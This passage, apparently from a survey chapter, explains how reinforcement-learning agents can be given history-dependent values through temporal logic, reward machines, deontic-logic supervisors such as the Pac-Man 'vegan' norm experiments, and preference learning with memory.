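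I don't think this shows that discounting is always wrong. With *p* = 0.001, the lender takes nearly three years on average to turn up, and most lenders would rather the agent used the post. If she is owed the coin within 30 days, waiting succeeds with probability 0.96 when *p* = 0.1 and 0.03 when *p* = 0.001, so the better choice depends on *p*. Discounting acts roughly like an unstated deadline. A designer who wants a deadline can put it in the formula, where other people can read it.

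### Paying by the long-run average

Without discounting, an agent can maximise its average reward per step over an endless history. Alur and colleagues show that this works for reaching a goal and for avoiding something for ever. In the café example, a machine gives no reward until the agent repays the coin, then gives 1 at every step. Waiting then averages 1 and posting averages 0.9, whatever *p* is.

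The machine needs its memory, because Le and colleagues prove that no average of a Markov reward can make the car visit the petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then drives around for ever gets the same average reward as one that only drives around, since a single step doesn't change the average over an endless history.

Values that require something to happen again and again are harder. Suppose Ben should visit his grandmother infinitely often, and a machine pays 1 for each day with a visit. Ben has two options:

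- He can settle for a certain visit every thousand days, which satisfies the formula with probability 1 and averages 0.001.
- He can apply for a job near her. With probability 0.9 he gets it and visits daily, and otherwise he never sees her again. This satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and averages 0.9.

The machine ranks the job higher. A larger machine could keep giving reward for a thousand days after each visit, but it would still fail on some schedule with rarer visits. Alur and colleagues prove that every finite machine whose only input is whether a visit took place has this problem in some environment. They leave open whether a machine could succeed if its designer knew the environment's states and actions.

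Le and colleagues proved that it could. Their machine looks for a routine that appears, from the transitions so far, to satisfy the formula for ever. It gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent follows the routine, so a visit every thousand days can earn as much reward as a daily one. The machine needs a very large memory because it records which transitions have occurred. Even in the petrol example, two places, two actions and three memory states allow 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 transitions, and so up to 2²⁴, or about 17 million, different records.

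### When has the agent learnt enough?

Le and colleagues also show how an agent can learn from this machine. In round *k*, the agent solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/*k*. Its solution is within 1/*k* of the best value, except with probability at most 1/*k*². These probabilities add up to less than 1.65 over all rounds, so the agent fails only finitely often. Its policy is optimal from some round onwards, but nobody can calculate in advance which round.

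Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) explain why in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They ask for a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. The designer chooses how close to optimal the policy must be and how often the algorithm may fail. Whatever the transition probabilities are, the algorithm must meet that standard after a number of practice steps that depends only on her choices, the formula and the number of states and actions.

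They prove that an LTL formula allows this guarantee only if there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether a history satisfies it. The only value in the table that meets this condition is keeping one promise within two steps. "Keep every promise within two steps" doesn't meet it, because the agent may go on making promises forever. A designer could get the guarantee by limiting the formula to promises made in the first year.

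An example like theirs has two closed doors. Whenever the agent knocks, the door opens with probability *p*. Behind one door is the lender, and behind the other is a thief who will take the coin for good. An agent that knows the right door can knock until it opens and so repay with certainty. If neither door opens during practice, the agent can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time. The chance that neither opens in *N* knocks is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so to choose wrongly at most 10% of the time, the agent needs

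$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \le 0.1.$$

That takes 16 knocks if *p* = 0.1, 1,609 if *p* = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if *p* is one in a million. If the agent doesn't know *p*, no fixed number of knocks is enough. Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms on a problem of this kind and found that the algorithms needed more practice as *p* fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

Discounted reward avoids the problem because very slow successes are worth almost nothing. With γ = 0.99 and *p* at one in a million, even the right door is worth about 0.0001, so an agent that picks the wrong one is still close to optimal. The PAC guarantee for discounted reward is therefore weak evidence that this agent will ever repay the coin.

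Over an endless career, the formula "never violate a right" treats rare and frequent violations alike. A surgeon with a one-in-a-million risk of operating on the wrong patient in each operation will almost certainly do so eventually, so her probability of satisfying the formula is 0, the same as for a surgeon who gets it wrong one time in ten. A surgeon with no risk has a probability of 1, but no finite amount of practice can distinguish her from one whose risk is one in a million or less. Littman and colleagues call LTL "too unforgiving" for learning, and Alur and colleagues prove that no PAC algorithm exists for such formulas.

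### Weaker guarantees and softer formulas

A designer can get a guarantee if she knows more about the environment. For example, if she knows that *p* is at least 0.001, then 1,609 knocks are enough. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026), PAC guarantees for general LTL still depend on knowing something like the smallest transition probability or how quickly the environment settles down. The paper's own algorithm improves its estimates of unknown quantities in stages and approaches an optimal policy in the limit. It is designed for reaching a goal, but the result also applies to LTL.

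Many other methods add a setting that the designer must choose. Alur and colleagues describe one that ends the task in success with a small probability whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, such as "nothing owed". If that probability is 1%, an agent that owes nothing for 100 steps, then makes a promise and never keeps it, has a 63% chance of ending in success before it breaks its word. It scores higher than an agent that satisfies the formula half the time and otherwise fails at the outset. With a probability of 0.01%, the promise-breaker's score falls to 1%, but 0.01% might still be too high in another environment. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) notes that a whole line of such methods is sure to give the right policy only in a limit that the designer can't reach. A newer method in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision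 Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also combines the environment with an automaton and has a guarantee of optimality.

Littman and colleagues instead change the meaning of LTL's operators so that each can expire at random. If "eventually repaid" has a 1% chance of expiring after each day, the agent must repay the lender before a random deadline, on average 100 days away. "Never violate a right" succeeds if it expires before any violation. The surgeon who makes one mistake in a million operations now scores 0.9999, and the one who makes one in ten scores 0.08. Learning becomes possible because small errors in the agent's estimates no longer change the scores drastically. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) gives a PAC algorithm for a related logic and translates formulas with a single discount factor into reward machines.

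But the café problem returns, because the probability that the lender turns up before the deadline is *p*/(1 − 0.99(1 − *p*)), which equals the discounted value of waiting. With *p* = 0.001, the agent goes back to posting the coin.

### Rankings that only one method can express

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. It counts one method as at least as expressive as another only if, in every environment, the first can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the second can. LTL, discounted reward machines and the average of a Markov reward can each express a task that the other two can't. The reasons differ slightly from those in the café example, because here the designer may know the transition probabilities. Three small cases illustrate them.

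Suppose an agent must choose over and over, forever, whether to steal. The LTL objective "never steal" gives a score of 1 to the policy that never steals and 0 to every policy that steals with any positive probability each time. Discounted return changes continuously with that probability, even if the reward depends on history, and so does average reward in this example. If either gave the same score to every policy that sometimes steals, it would therefore have to give that score to the policy that never steals.

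Suppose the roofer has two jobs left and then retires for ever. He can keep both promises, break one or break both. A reward machine that gives −1 for each broken promise ranks keeping both first and breaking both last. If nothing is random, each policy produces one history, and an LTL formula is either true or false of that history. The formula therefore has only two scores and can't rank all three policies. The average reward is the same for all three because it depends only on his endless retirement.

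For average reward, suppose Carla lives in a bad town, worth 0 a year, and can move permanently to a fair one, worth 1, or a good one, worth 2. Any policy that never chooses the fair town and gives her a fixed, nonzero chance each year of moving to the good one averages 2, however long she takes. Moving to the fair town averages 1 and staying put averages 0. LTL again has too few scores to separate these three averages. A discounted return can't rank all the policies that average 2 equally and still rank staying put below them, because their returns approach that of staying put as the yearly chance of moving shrinks to zero.

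The comparison includes far more expressive methods, such as ranking all policies directly. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive methods is practical to optimise in general.

In the roofer's case, a designer using LTL alone can write "break no promises" or "break at most one", but no single formula can rank none above one and one above two. An agent told never to violate a right can no longer satisfy the formula after one violation, so it gets the same score whether it then makes amends or violates a thousand more. If the designer joins that rule to "keep every promise within two steps" in one formula, a single violation also removes the agent's reason to keep its promises.

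## What should an agent do after it has broken a rule?

A person who breaks one duty usually acquires another. If the roofer breaks his promise to Mrs Hall, he ought to ring her, apologise and offer another day. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when somebody has violated another obligation. It depends on two past events, since the roofer owes the apology only if he made a promise and then broke it.

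Traffic rules can contain such obligations too. Suppose a self-driving car must keep at least 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. Under a second rule, if the vehicle behind is closer than 10 metres, the car must slow down to widen the gap in front, so that it won't have to brake hard later. Say the gaps are 12 metres in front and 6 behind. They add up to 18, so the car can't have 10 metres on both sides wherever it moves between the other two. Moving up by 4 metres would leave 8 in front and 10 behind, and falling back by 2 would leave 14 and 4. Either move violates the first rule on one side, so counting violations of that rule doesn't favour either one, but the second rule requires the car to fall back.

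### Chisholm's paradox

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. In its standard system, $Op$ means that $p$ ought to be the case, and it is true if $p$ holds in every ideal world, where nobody does anything wrong. It follows that if $O(p \to q)$ and $Op$ are both true, so is $Oq$. Also, $Op$ and $O\neg p$ can't both be true, because there is at least one ideal world, and $p$ and $\neg p$ can't both hold in it.

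In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a case that this system can't handle. The man in it is usually called Jones.

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

All four sentences can be true together, and none of them follows from the others. Write $g$ for "Jones goes" and $t$ for "Jones tells them". The most literal translation is

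$$Og, \qquad O(g \to t), \qquad \neg g \to O\neg t, \qquad \neg g.$$

The first two give $Ot$ and the last two give $O\neg t$, so the translation is contradictory.

Translating the third sentence in the same way as the second, as $O(\neg g \to \neg t)$, makes it follow from $Og$. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any statement beginning "if he doesn't go" is trivially true there, including "if he doesn't go, he tells them he is coming". Translating the second sentence in the same way as the third, as $g \to Ot$, makes it follow from the fact that he doesn't go. Each translation therefore makes the four sentences inconsistent or one of them redundant.

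The driving rules have the same form if we add the rule that a car with enough room behind it should hold its speed. No ideal world contains a tailgater, so we can't work out what the car should do about one by looking only at ideal worlds.

### Two repairs

The first repair ranks all the worlds instead of only picking out the ideal ones. A conditional obligation, $O(p \mid q)$, is true if $p$ holds in the best of the worlds where $q$ holds. Suppose it is best if Jones goes and tells them he is coming, second best if he goes unannounced, third best if he stays at home and says nothing, and worst if he stays at home after saying he would come. Under this single ranking, he ought to go, he ought to tell them given that he goes, and he ought not to tell them given that he doesn't.

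It is still unclear what Jones ought to do now that he has stayed at home. Factual detachment infers $Op$ from $q$ and $O(p \mid q)$, so it implies that he ought not to tell them. Deontic detachment infers $Op$ from $Oq$ and $O(p \mid q)$, so it implies that he ought to tell them. A logic that allows both without restriction brings the contradiction back. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) uses factual detachment, which is more useful for an agent that has to act in its actual situation.

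The second repair, defeasible deontic logic, lets a stronger rule defeat a weaker one. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a law that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. The permission blocks the prohibition for safe right turns and leaves it in force for everything else. An obligation is established only if a rule whose conditions are met supports it, and every contrary rule either fails to apply or loses to a stronger rule.

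Three rules describe Jones's case: he ought to go; if he goes, he ought to say that he is coming; if he doesn't go, he ought not to say so. Jones doesn't go, so the second rule doesn't apply and no rule conflicts with the third. In this logic, it follows that Jones ought to go and ought not to say that he is coming. He has violated the first of these obligations but can still meet the other.

A rule defeated by a stronger duty is different from a broken one. In Neufeld's example, a parent exceeds the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. If the duty to the child is stronger, speeding is not a violation under the logic, which seems right for a speed limit. But a roofer who missed an appointment for the same reason would still owe his client a phone call. The designer can allow for this by making the duty to call depend on the missed appointment, whether or not missing it was wrong.

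### Why describing good histories isn't enough

Formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL) are true or false of histories, and Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove that no LTL operator can mean "ought". Suppose one did, so that a formula stating an obligation was true of exactly the histories that comply with it. The formula's negation would mean that there is no such obligation, which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every history complies with it and the negation is always true. A history that complied with the obligation would therefore satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible.

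A designer can still use LTL to describe the histories that comply, for instance with "always (if $q$, then $p$)". This is harder with contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when the agent violates another obligation. James Forrester's 1984 example has two rules: don't murder, and if you murder, do it gently. If the formula demands full compliance, the agent must never murder, so the second rule is redundant. If the formula excuses a violation when the agent meets the obligation it triggers, gentle murderers comply and the first rule is redundant.

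Neufeld and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore and carries them to a market. Bandits attack the merchant in dangerous areas, where it can fight, try to escape or negotiate by handing over its goods. One rule forbids entering dangerous areas, and another requires the merchant to negotiate if it is in one. Every route from home passes through one dangerous area. The merchant can avoid a second, but the more profitable route goes through it. The merchant can never leave home under the full-compliance formula, while its best route under the weaker one goes through both areas.

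### A supervisor for Pac-Man

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), added a supervisor that uses defeasible deontic logic to an agent that had already learnt to play Pac-Man. Pac-Man collects food pellets in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. If it eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each. The supervisor runs before each move and applies a "vegan" rule that forbids eating ghosts.

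1. The norm base supplies the rules. One forbids eating ghosts. Others define terms: moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and within reach to the north.
2. A translator turns the current position into logic. If Pac-Man is at (2, 3) and a scared ghost is at (2, 4), it lists those facts and the actions available, and adds a rule that a ghost in that square is within reach to the north.
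3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out what follows. Eating the ghost is forbidden and moving north would count as eating it, so moving north is forbidden.
4. A filter removes the forbidden actions. The agent's own policy then picks the remaining action with the highest expected score.
5. If no action remains, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It supposes in turn that each action is obligatory, counts the rules that apply, and subtracts the rules that this supposition defeats. The policy chooses among the actions with the highest result.

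As long as some action complies, the supervisor works like Nozick's side constraints, which rule out options before the agent compares the rest. When no action complies, the supervisor starts counting, an idea that comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts between Vedic commands and preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) tested several norm bases over 1,000 games each, using a policy that had learnt to hunt scared ghosts.

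| Rules | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Eat no ghosts, and keep off power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, and keep out of the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 | 0 |

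The vegan rule cut the number of ghosts eaten in 1,000 games from about 1,740 to 43 and hardly affected how often Pac-Man won. Nearly all the violations happened when two scared ghosts trapped Pac-Man in a corridor, where even standing still could break the rule because a ghost might walk into him. In the 2021 tests, a less thoroughly trained agent ate no ghosts in 100 games under the same rule, so a short test can easily miss such cases.

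Forbidding Pac-Man to eat the power pellets prevented every violation, because the ghosts then never became scared. Pac-Man could still have won, since only the food pellets count toward winning, but it usually didn't. The extra rule created new places where ordinary ghosts could trap it. The policy also didn't take the rule into account. When the filter removed the policy's highest-ranked action, the next was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could then do so until a ghost ate it.

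Two further tests concerned what happens after a violation. In one, once Pac-Man had eaten a ghost, it could eat any others for the rest of the game. It broke the rule 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues think the points from later ghosts influenced what Pac-Man learnt, leading it into more situations where it couldn't avoid eating the first. To apply this permission, the supervisor had to keep a lasting record that Pac-Man had eaten a ghost, because the positions on the board don't show it.

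The other test used a contrary-to-duty rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. The researchers applied it to a recorded position in which every available action violated the vegan rule. Moving east or west now violated both rules, while standing still violated only the vegan rule, so the supervisor recommended standing still.

### Learning from penalties

The supervisor corrects one action at a time, so the agent never learns to plan around the rules. Neufeld compares the agent to a car that reaches a private road and has to turn back, when it could have taken a better route from the start. If the street leading to the private road is one-way, the car has to break one rule or another.

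His 2022 method therefore uses the theorem prover during training. The agent receives a second reward, which is −1 if the prover shows that its action is forbidden and 0 otherwise. In one version, the agent first finds the actions with the highest expected total of this second reward, and then uses the game score to choose among them. He tested this on a small Pac-Man board with one ghost, again over 1,000 games.

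| Penalties in training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Training alone left about a sixth of the violations, and supervision alone made the agent play badly. Together, they left one violation in 1,000 games.

Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are best under the second reward. Doubling the penalty doubles every policy's expected total, so the policies' ranking stays the same. No number of points in the game can outweigh the second reward, because it has absolute priority in this version. Neufeld also tried a weighted sum of the two rewards, which produced the same behaviour in these tests, but this works only if the weight on the rules is large enough.

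*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) uses the merchant to show that the method fails on contrary-to-duty obligations. Once the merchant is in a dangerous area, it has already broken the first rule, so it gets −1 whatever it does. Fighting the bandits and handing over the goods tie on the second reward, and the merchant fights because fighting lets it keep its goods.

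The 2024 version counts violations. A violation is anything that the prover can show to be obligatory but can't show to be the case. Fighting violates both the rule to stay out of danger and the rule to negotiate, while handing over the goods violates only the first. The agent now chooses in three stages:

1. It keeps the actions with the best expected total of the second reward.
2. Among these, it keeps the ones with the fewest violations at the present step.
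3. Among these, it takes the one with the highest ordinary reward.

The merchant trained this way hands over its goods in the dangerous area it can't avoid and stays out of the other one.

The new definition of a violation also solves a problem with rules that an agent can satisfy in several ways. Suppose singing to the bandits counts as negotiating too. The older system could only exclude actions that it had shown to be forbidden, so the designer had to turn "negotiate" into commands about particular actions. "Hand over the goods" and "sing" would then both be obligatory, and each would forbid the other, because the merchant can do only one thing at a time. Under the new definition, either action counts as negotiating, so neither breaks the rule.

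But the first stage still uses a penalty of −1 for any step with a violation, however many rules the step breaks, so the agent would rather break three rules in one step than one rule in each of the next two steps. In this game, fighting and negotiating each take one step to end an attack. If negotiating took one step longer, the merchant would spend an extra step in the dangerous area and collect an extra penalty. The first stage would then eliminate negotiation before the count of violations mattered, and the merchant would go back to fighting.

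The method also allows an agent to break a rule on purpose. On a map with four dangerous areas, the merchant entered one it could have avoided, because the way round led through two others. Neufeld presents this as an advantage. The same reasoning would have the roofer let Mrs Hall down to keep five later promises. Discounting also affects it in the same way, so the merchant breaks the rule now only if the later violations are near enough.

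Running a theorem prover at every step is slow. Neufeld avoids this by calculating in advance a table of the number of violations for every combination of relevant facts and actions. In the merchant game, building the table took about half a second and cut the time for 500 rounds of training from 733 milliseconds to 3. However, the table doubles in size with every additional fact.

### Restraining bolts

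Neufeld's supervisor can't express obligations with deadlines, such as repaying a loan by Friday. Restraining bolts, named after the devices that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars*, can express them because they use a version of LTL for finite histories. In the original technique, by Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues, a designer attaches a reward to each formula. Software turns the formulas into automata whose memory states become part of the agent's state, much as with a reward machine.

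Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), show how rewarding compliance can backfire. On a small map, a merchant agent earns 50 points for extracting wood or ore and 100 for each item it delivers to market. A rule forbids taking wood from trees, and the restraining bolt gives a reward of *r* at every step as long as the merchant hasn't broken the rule. The merchant also complies when there is no tree nearby, so it can keep collecting *r* by staying in a dangerous area and failing to escape. After 15 attempts, it has taken too much damage and loses 50 points.

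With γ = 0.9, obeying the rule is better than taking the wood only if *r* is above 103.14, and going to market is better than staying with the bandits only if *r* is below 59.99, so no value of *r* does both.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore write formulas that describe violations and attach a penalty to each. The merchant no longer earns anything by waiting, so in this example any penalty above 103.14 works. Each formula can have its own penalty, so a merchant that enters a dangerous area and then fights can receive two penalties. A formula can also require an event to happen before a deadline or a condition to hold until then. Neufeld and colleagues report that the method handled contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and deadlines in their case studies.

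The size of the penalty matters again here, because the agent adds it to its ordinary reward. To deter the merchant from taking the wood, the penalty must exceed $50 + 100\gamma^6 = 103.14$, where 50 is the reward for extracting the wood and 100 is its price at the market six steps later. If the price rose to 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed 581, and a merchant trained with a penalty of 200 would get more reward by taking the wood. In a 2025 follow-up, the same three researchers treated each norm as a separate objective, so that an algorithm can choose the weights and put some norms ahead of others.

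*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas, 2024) uses deontic logic to check an agent's values rather than supply them. In its logic, what an agent ought to do depends on which of its options have the highest expected value. One algorithm checks whether the agent has the obligations its designer intended, and another modifies the agent's policy if it doesn't. Such a check could reveal that the roofer's reward of −1 for each broken promise wrongly makes his duty to Mrs Hall depend on how soon the other promises fall due. The designer could then correct the reward before anyone used it.

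### Who writes the rules?

For all these methods, someone has to write the norms, including the definitions that connect them to what the agent can observe. In one of Neufeld's tests, Pac-Man's only duty was to be benevolent. Further rules stated that eating a person isn't benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. From these rules, the theorem prover derived that Pac-Man mustn't eat blue ghosts. It would also have accepted a rule that eating a blue ghost doesn't count as eating a person.

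Definitions can also miss cases. Under the rule against eating blue ghosts, Pac-Man once reached a power pellet at the same moment as a blue ghost. The ghost wasn't scared when Pac-Man chose its move, so the move didn't count as eating the ghost, even though Pac-Man ate it. The supervisor's records helped the researchers find this gap, and they added a rule to keep Pac-Man away from power pellets when a ghost was near. They didn't have to retrain the agent, which is an advantage over building the norms into a reward. In a real car, a gap like this in the rules might be discovered only through an accident.

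The tests so far are small games, and the 2021 paper concedes that Pac-Man offers few opportunities to work with meaningful ethical norms. The supervisor also receives the exact position of every ghost. A supervisor for the roofer would have to recognise a promise in ordinary conversation and judge whether "I'll try to come on Friday" is one.

Counting violations also treats every violation as equally bad. If an agent must either drop litter in two places or injure one person, it will injure the person to keep the count low. Ranking the rules doesn't always help, since the logic uses the ranking only when two rules directly contradict each other, and "don't litter" doesn't contradict "don't injure anyone". Neufeld suggests that future work could weight violations. But if an injury counted as 1,000 pieces of litter, an agent that added up the weights would injure somebody to avoid dropping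 1,001 pieces.

If the norms have absolute priority over the agent's task, the designer doesn't have to weigh them against money or points, but Neufeld points out that some tasks are important enough to justify a violation. An ambulance that puts every traffic rule ahead of its task will wait at a red light even if the patient is dying. To prevent this, its designer would have to make saving the patient one of the norms and rank it above stopping at red lights.

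## Can history-dependent values be learned from people?

The designer of an ambulance may fail to write down every norm in advance, but most people can watch two drives and say which was better. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare pairs of short recordings of an agent's behaviour, a program fits a reward to their answers, and the agent learns to maximise that reward.

### From comparisons to a reward

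Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, describe the usual way to fit the reward. The program gives every combination of state and action a score and adds up the scores along each recording. If the totals are $G_1$ and $G_0$, the model predicts that a person will prefer recording 1 with probability

$$\Pr(1 \succ 0) = \frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1} + e^{G_0}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the totals differ by 1, people should choose the recording with the higher total 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's answers as closely as possible.

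The method assumes that each step's score does not depend on earlier steps and that people give every step equal weight. Recent work still often makes these assumptions. *SENIOR* (2025) sums per-step scores in this way, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a reward that depends only on the state.

Suppose Anna watches four recordings of the coin example. She prefers the one where the agent repays a loan to the one where it keeps the loan, and the one where it keeps a gift to the one where it hands the gift back. As before, the two recordings she prefers contain, taken together, the same steps as the other two, so no scores for individual steps can fit both preferences.

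Training still produces a reward. Let $d$ be the score for handing the coin over minus the score for keeping it. The model gives Anna's answer about loans a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$ and her answer about gifts a probability of $1/(1+e^{d})$. If she judges as many loans as gifts, the best fit is $d = 0$, which gives each answer a probability of 1/2 however many recordings she compares. If three-quarters of the pairs show loans, the best fit is $d = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$ and the agent learns to hand over every coin, including gifts, while if three-quarters show gifts, it learns to keep every coin, including loans. Whether the agent breaks its promises therefore depends on the mix of loans and gifts in the recordings the designer happened to show.

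Either of the lopsided models agrees with 75% of Anna's answers, and a designer could easily attribute the rest to carelessness. *PrefMoE* (2026) points out that most methods fit a single reward as if all the answers came from one consistent source, and it combines several models to allow for people who disagree. Anna is perfectly consistent, but a model without memory can't distinguish her from two people with opposite tastes.

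A designer could also skip the reward and train the agent on comparisons directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026), Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues say that comparisons can express some goals that a single-number reward can't. But they prove that in their setting, stationary policies do as well as policies with memory. Memory makes a difference in the coin example, so their setting can't include that example unless the state records the loan.

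### Learning what to remember

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, let the model learn its own memory. They write the value of a trajectory as

$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t),$$

where $h$ is a hidden memory and δ is the rule that updates it. For the coin, one number that changes after a loan would be enough. Their training data gave a single number for each whole trajectory. From these numbers, a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step, had to work out both which steps earned the value and what to remember.

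In four of the five test tasks, the agent moved around a small area with a treasure zone, and the state contained only the agent's position. In one of these, the treasure was worth nothing until the agent had fetched a key. In another, it was worth more the longer the agent had spent in a charging zone. In the fifth task, a simulated spacecraft had to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

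On the key task, the Markov model's average squared error in predicting a trajectory's value was 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the memory model that did best overall. Early and colleagues then trained agents that could see the learnt memory as well as the state. These agents did well, while agents given the correct reward but no memory did badly, as in the coin example. The memory model also tolerated mistakes in its data. On nearly every measure, the researchers had to swap at least 30% of the labels before it predicted as badly as the Markov model did with correct labels.

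However, a program produced all the labels, and the researchers knew beforehand that a memory of two numbers would be enough. The tests show that a network can recover a hidden memory when there is one, but not whether people's judgements depend on one.

Early and colleagues also warn that the hidden memory may represent a viewer's mood or bias instead of a fact about the world. The cold-water study, in which 22 of 32 students chose the trial with an extra half-minute of discomfort, illustrates the danger. The two trials were otherwise the same, so a summed score can fit this choice only by giving the extra half-minute a positive value, $\ln(22/10) \approx 0.79$. An agent maximising such a reward would keep people's hands in the water for as long as it could. A model with memory could instead learn something like the peak-end rule, which is closer to how the students judged but still treats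 the extra pain as an improvement. Neither model shows which human habits of judgement a designer would want an agent to adopt.

### Does memory help with human judgements?

Kim and colleagues used human judgements, most of which they made themselves. Their model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. The reward it assigns to each step can depend on everything up to that step. It also gives each step a weight that depends on the whole recording, so a decisive moment can count for more than an uneventful one.

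They tested it on simulated robots that crossed mazes, walked, hopped or moved objects, using 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task. Two later papers repeated parts of the experiment. The table averages their scores, where 100 is roughly expert performance or complete success.

| Tasks | Who judged | Markov reward | Transformer with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mazes, Kim and colleagues | The researchers | 20.2 | 49.4 |
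| Four mazes, *Uni-RLHF* | Crowd workers | 51.7 | 51.1 |
| Eight other tasks, Kim and colleagues | The researchers | 67.6 | 79.2 |
| The same eight, *Inverse Preference Learning* | The same judgements | 83.7 | Not repeated |

*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) tuned the Markov model more carefully and trained it on shorter sections cut from the recordings. A model with memory can't be trained this way, because cutting a recording removes the past that the reward depends on. The retuned Markov model beat Kim and colleagues' published scores on five of the eight tasks. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) collected new judgements from about 100 crowd workers, and the transformer's advantage disappeared on the medium and large mazes. With two other learning algorithms, the transformer did better on average, by 20 points in one set of walking and hopping tasks. *Uni-RLHF* concludes that the transformer is the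 more stable choice.

So the large gain in the first row may come more from a weak Markov model than from memory. Kim and colleagues also found that their transformer did well when a program answered the questions by adding up a Markov reward. They suggest that the transformer's reward is easier to learn from. If so, its success when people answered doesn't show that their judgements depended on history. The agents in the main tests also chose their actions from the current state alone. Such an agent couldn't repay only the loans, however much history its reward model used.

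Their best evidence that the reward needs memory is a one-legged robot that learnt from 300 comparisons to do two backflips in a single jump. In mid-air after one backflip, the robot looks much as it did before, so the reward has to depend on how many backflips it has completed. The agent trained with a Markov reward never learnt to do the double backflip.

People can also say which past event matters. *Uni-RLHF* lets annotators mark the important moments in a recording, such as picking up a key. An annotator could likewise mark the step at which the agent made a promise, so the network wouldn't have to find that step among thousands.

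### Inferring a reward machine from examples

A network's memory is a list of unlabelled numbers. Early and colleagues could plot their network's memory and see that it separated having the key from not having it, but only because the memory had two numbers. A reward machine would be easier to check because it has only a few memory states, which a person can read.

Programs can infer such a machine from examples. Suppose "gift, keep" earned 1 and "loan, keep" earned −3. The same last event earned different rewards, so the program has to put the two histories into different memory states. It can merge histories that nothing in the data separates, which makes the machine smaller. But if no example contains two loans, the smallest machine that fits may treat an agent with two loans as free of debt after one repayment. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable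 Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also notes, from earlier research, that the smallest machine isn't always the best one when an agent can't observe the full state.

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) use only the states that an agent passes through and information about its policy, with no record of rewards or events. Somebody who hands over some coins and keeps others in the same state must be remembering something, so the behaviour shows that a second memory state is needed. Their program can then query how chosen trajectories would continue, which might reveal the second loan. They demonstrated it in grid worlds. A related method in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. Human behaviour isn't, so a borrower who once forgot a debt could appear to care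 about a distinction that nobody has thought of.

Most such methods need to know which events to look for. Dewidar and Umili's method in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) learns the events and the machine together, from coordinates or images and the rewards that followed. In navigation tasks, their agents generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, and the advantage was clearest when there were items to avoid throughout. They told the program how many kinds of event there were, which a designer often won't know. Allowing it 30 memory states instead of 5 made little difference. The rewards came from the environment, so these tests don't involve people's judgements either.

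*RLAF* (2025) replaces the person with an automaton, which ranks one trajectory above another if, for instance, it completed more of the subtasks. This can help an agent learn a rule that the designer already has, but it can't be used to discover what rule people hold.

### Machines from sentences and pictures

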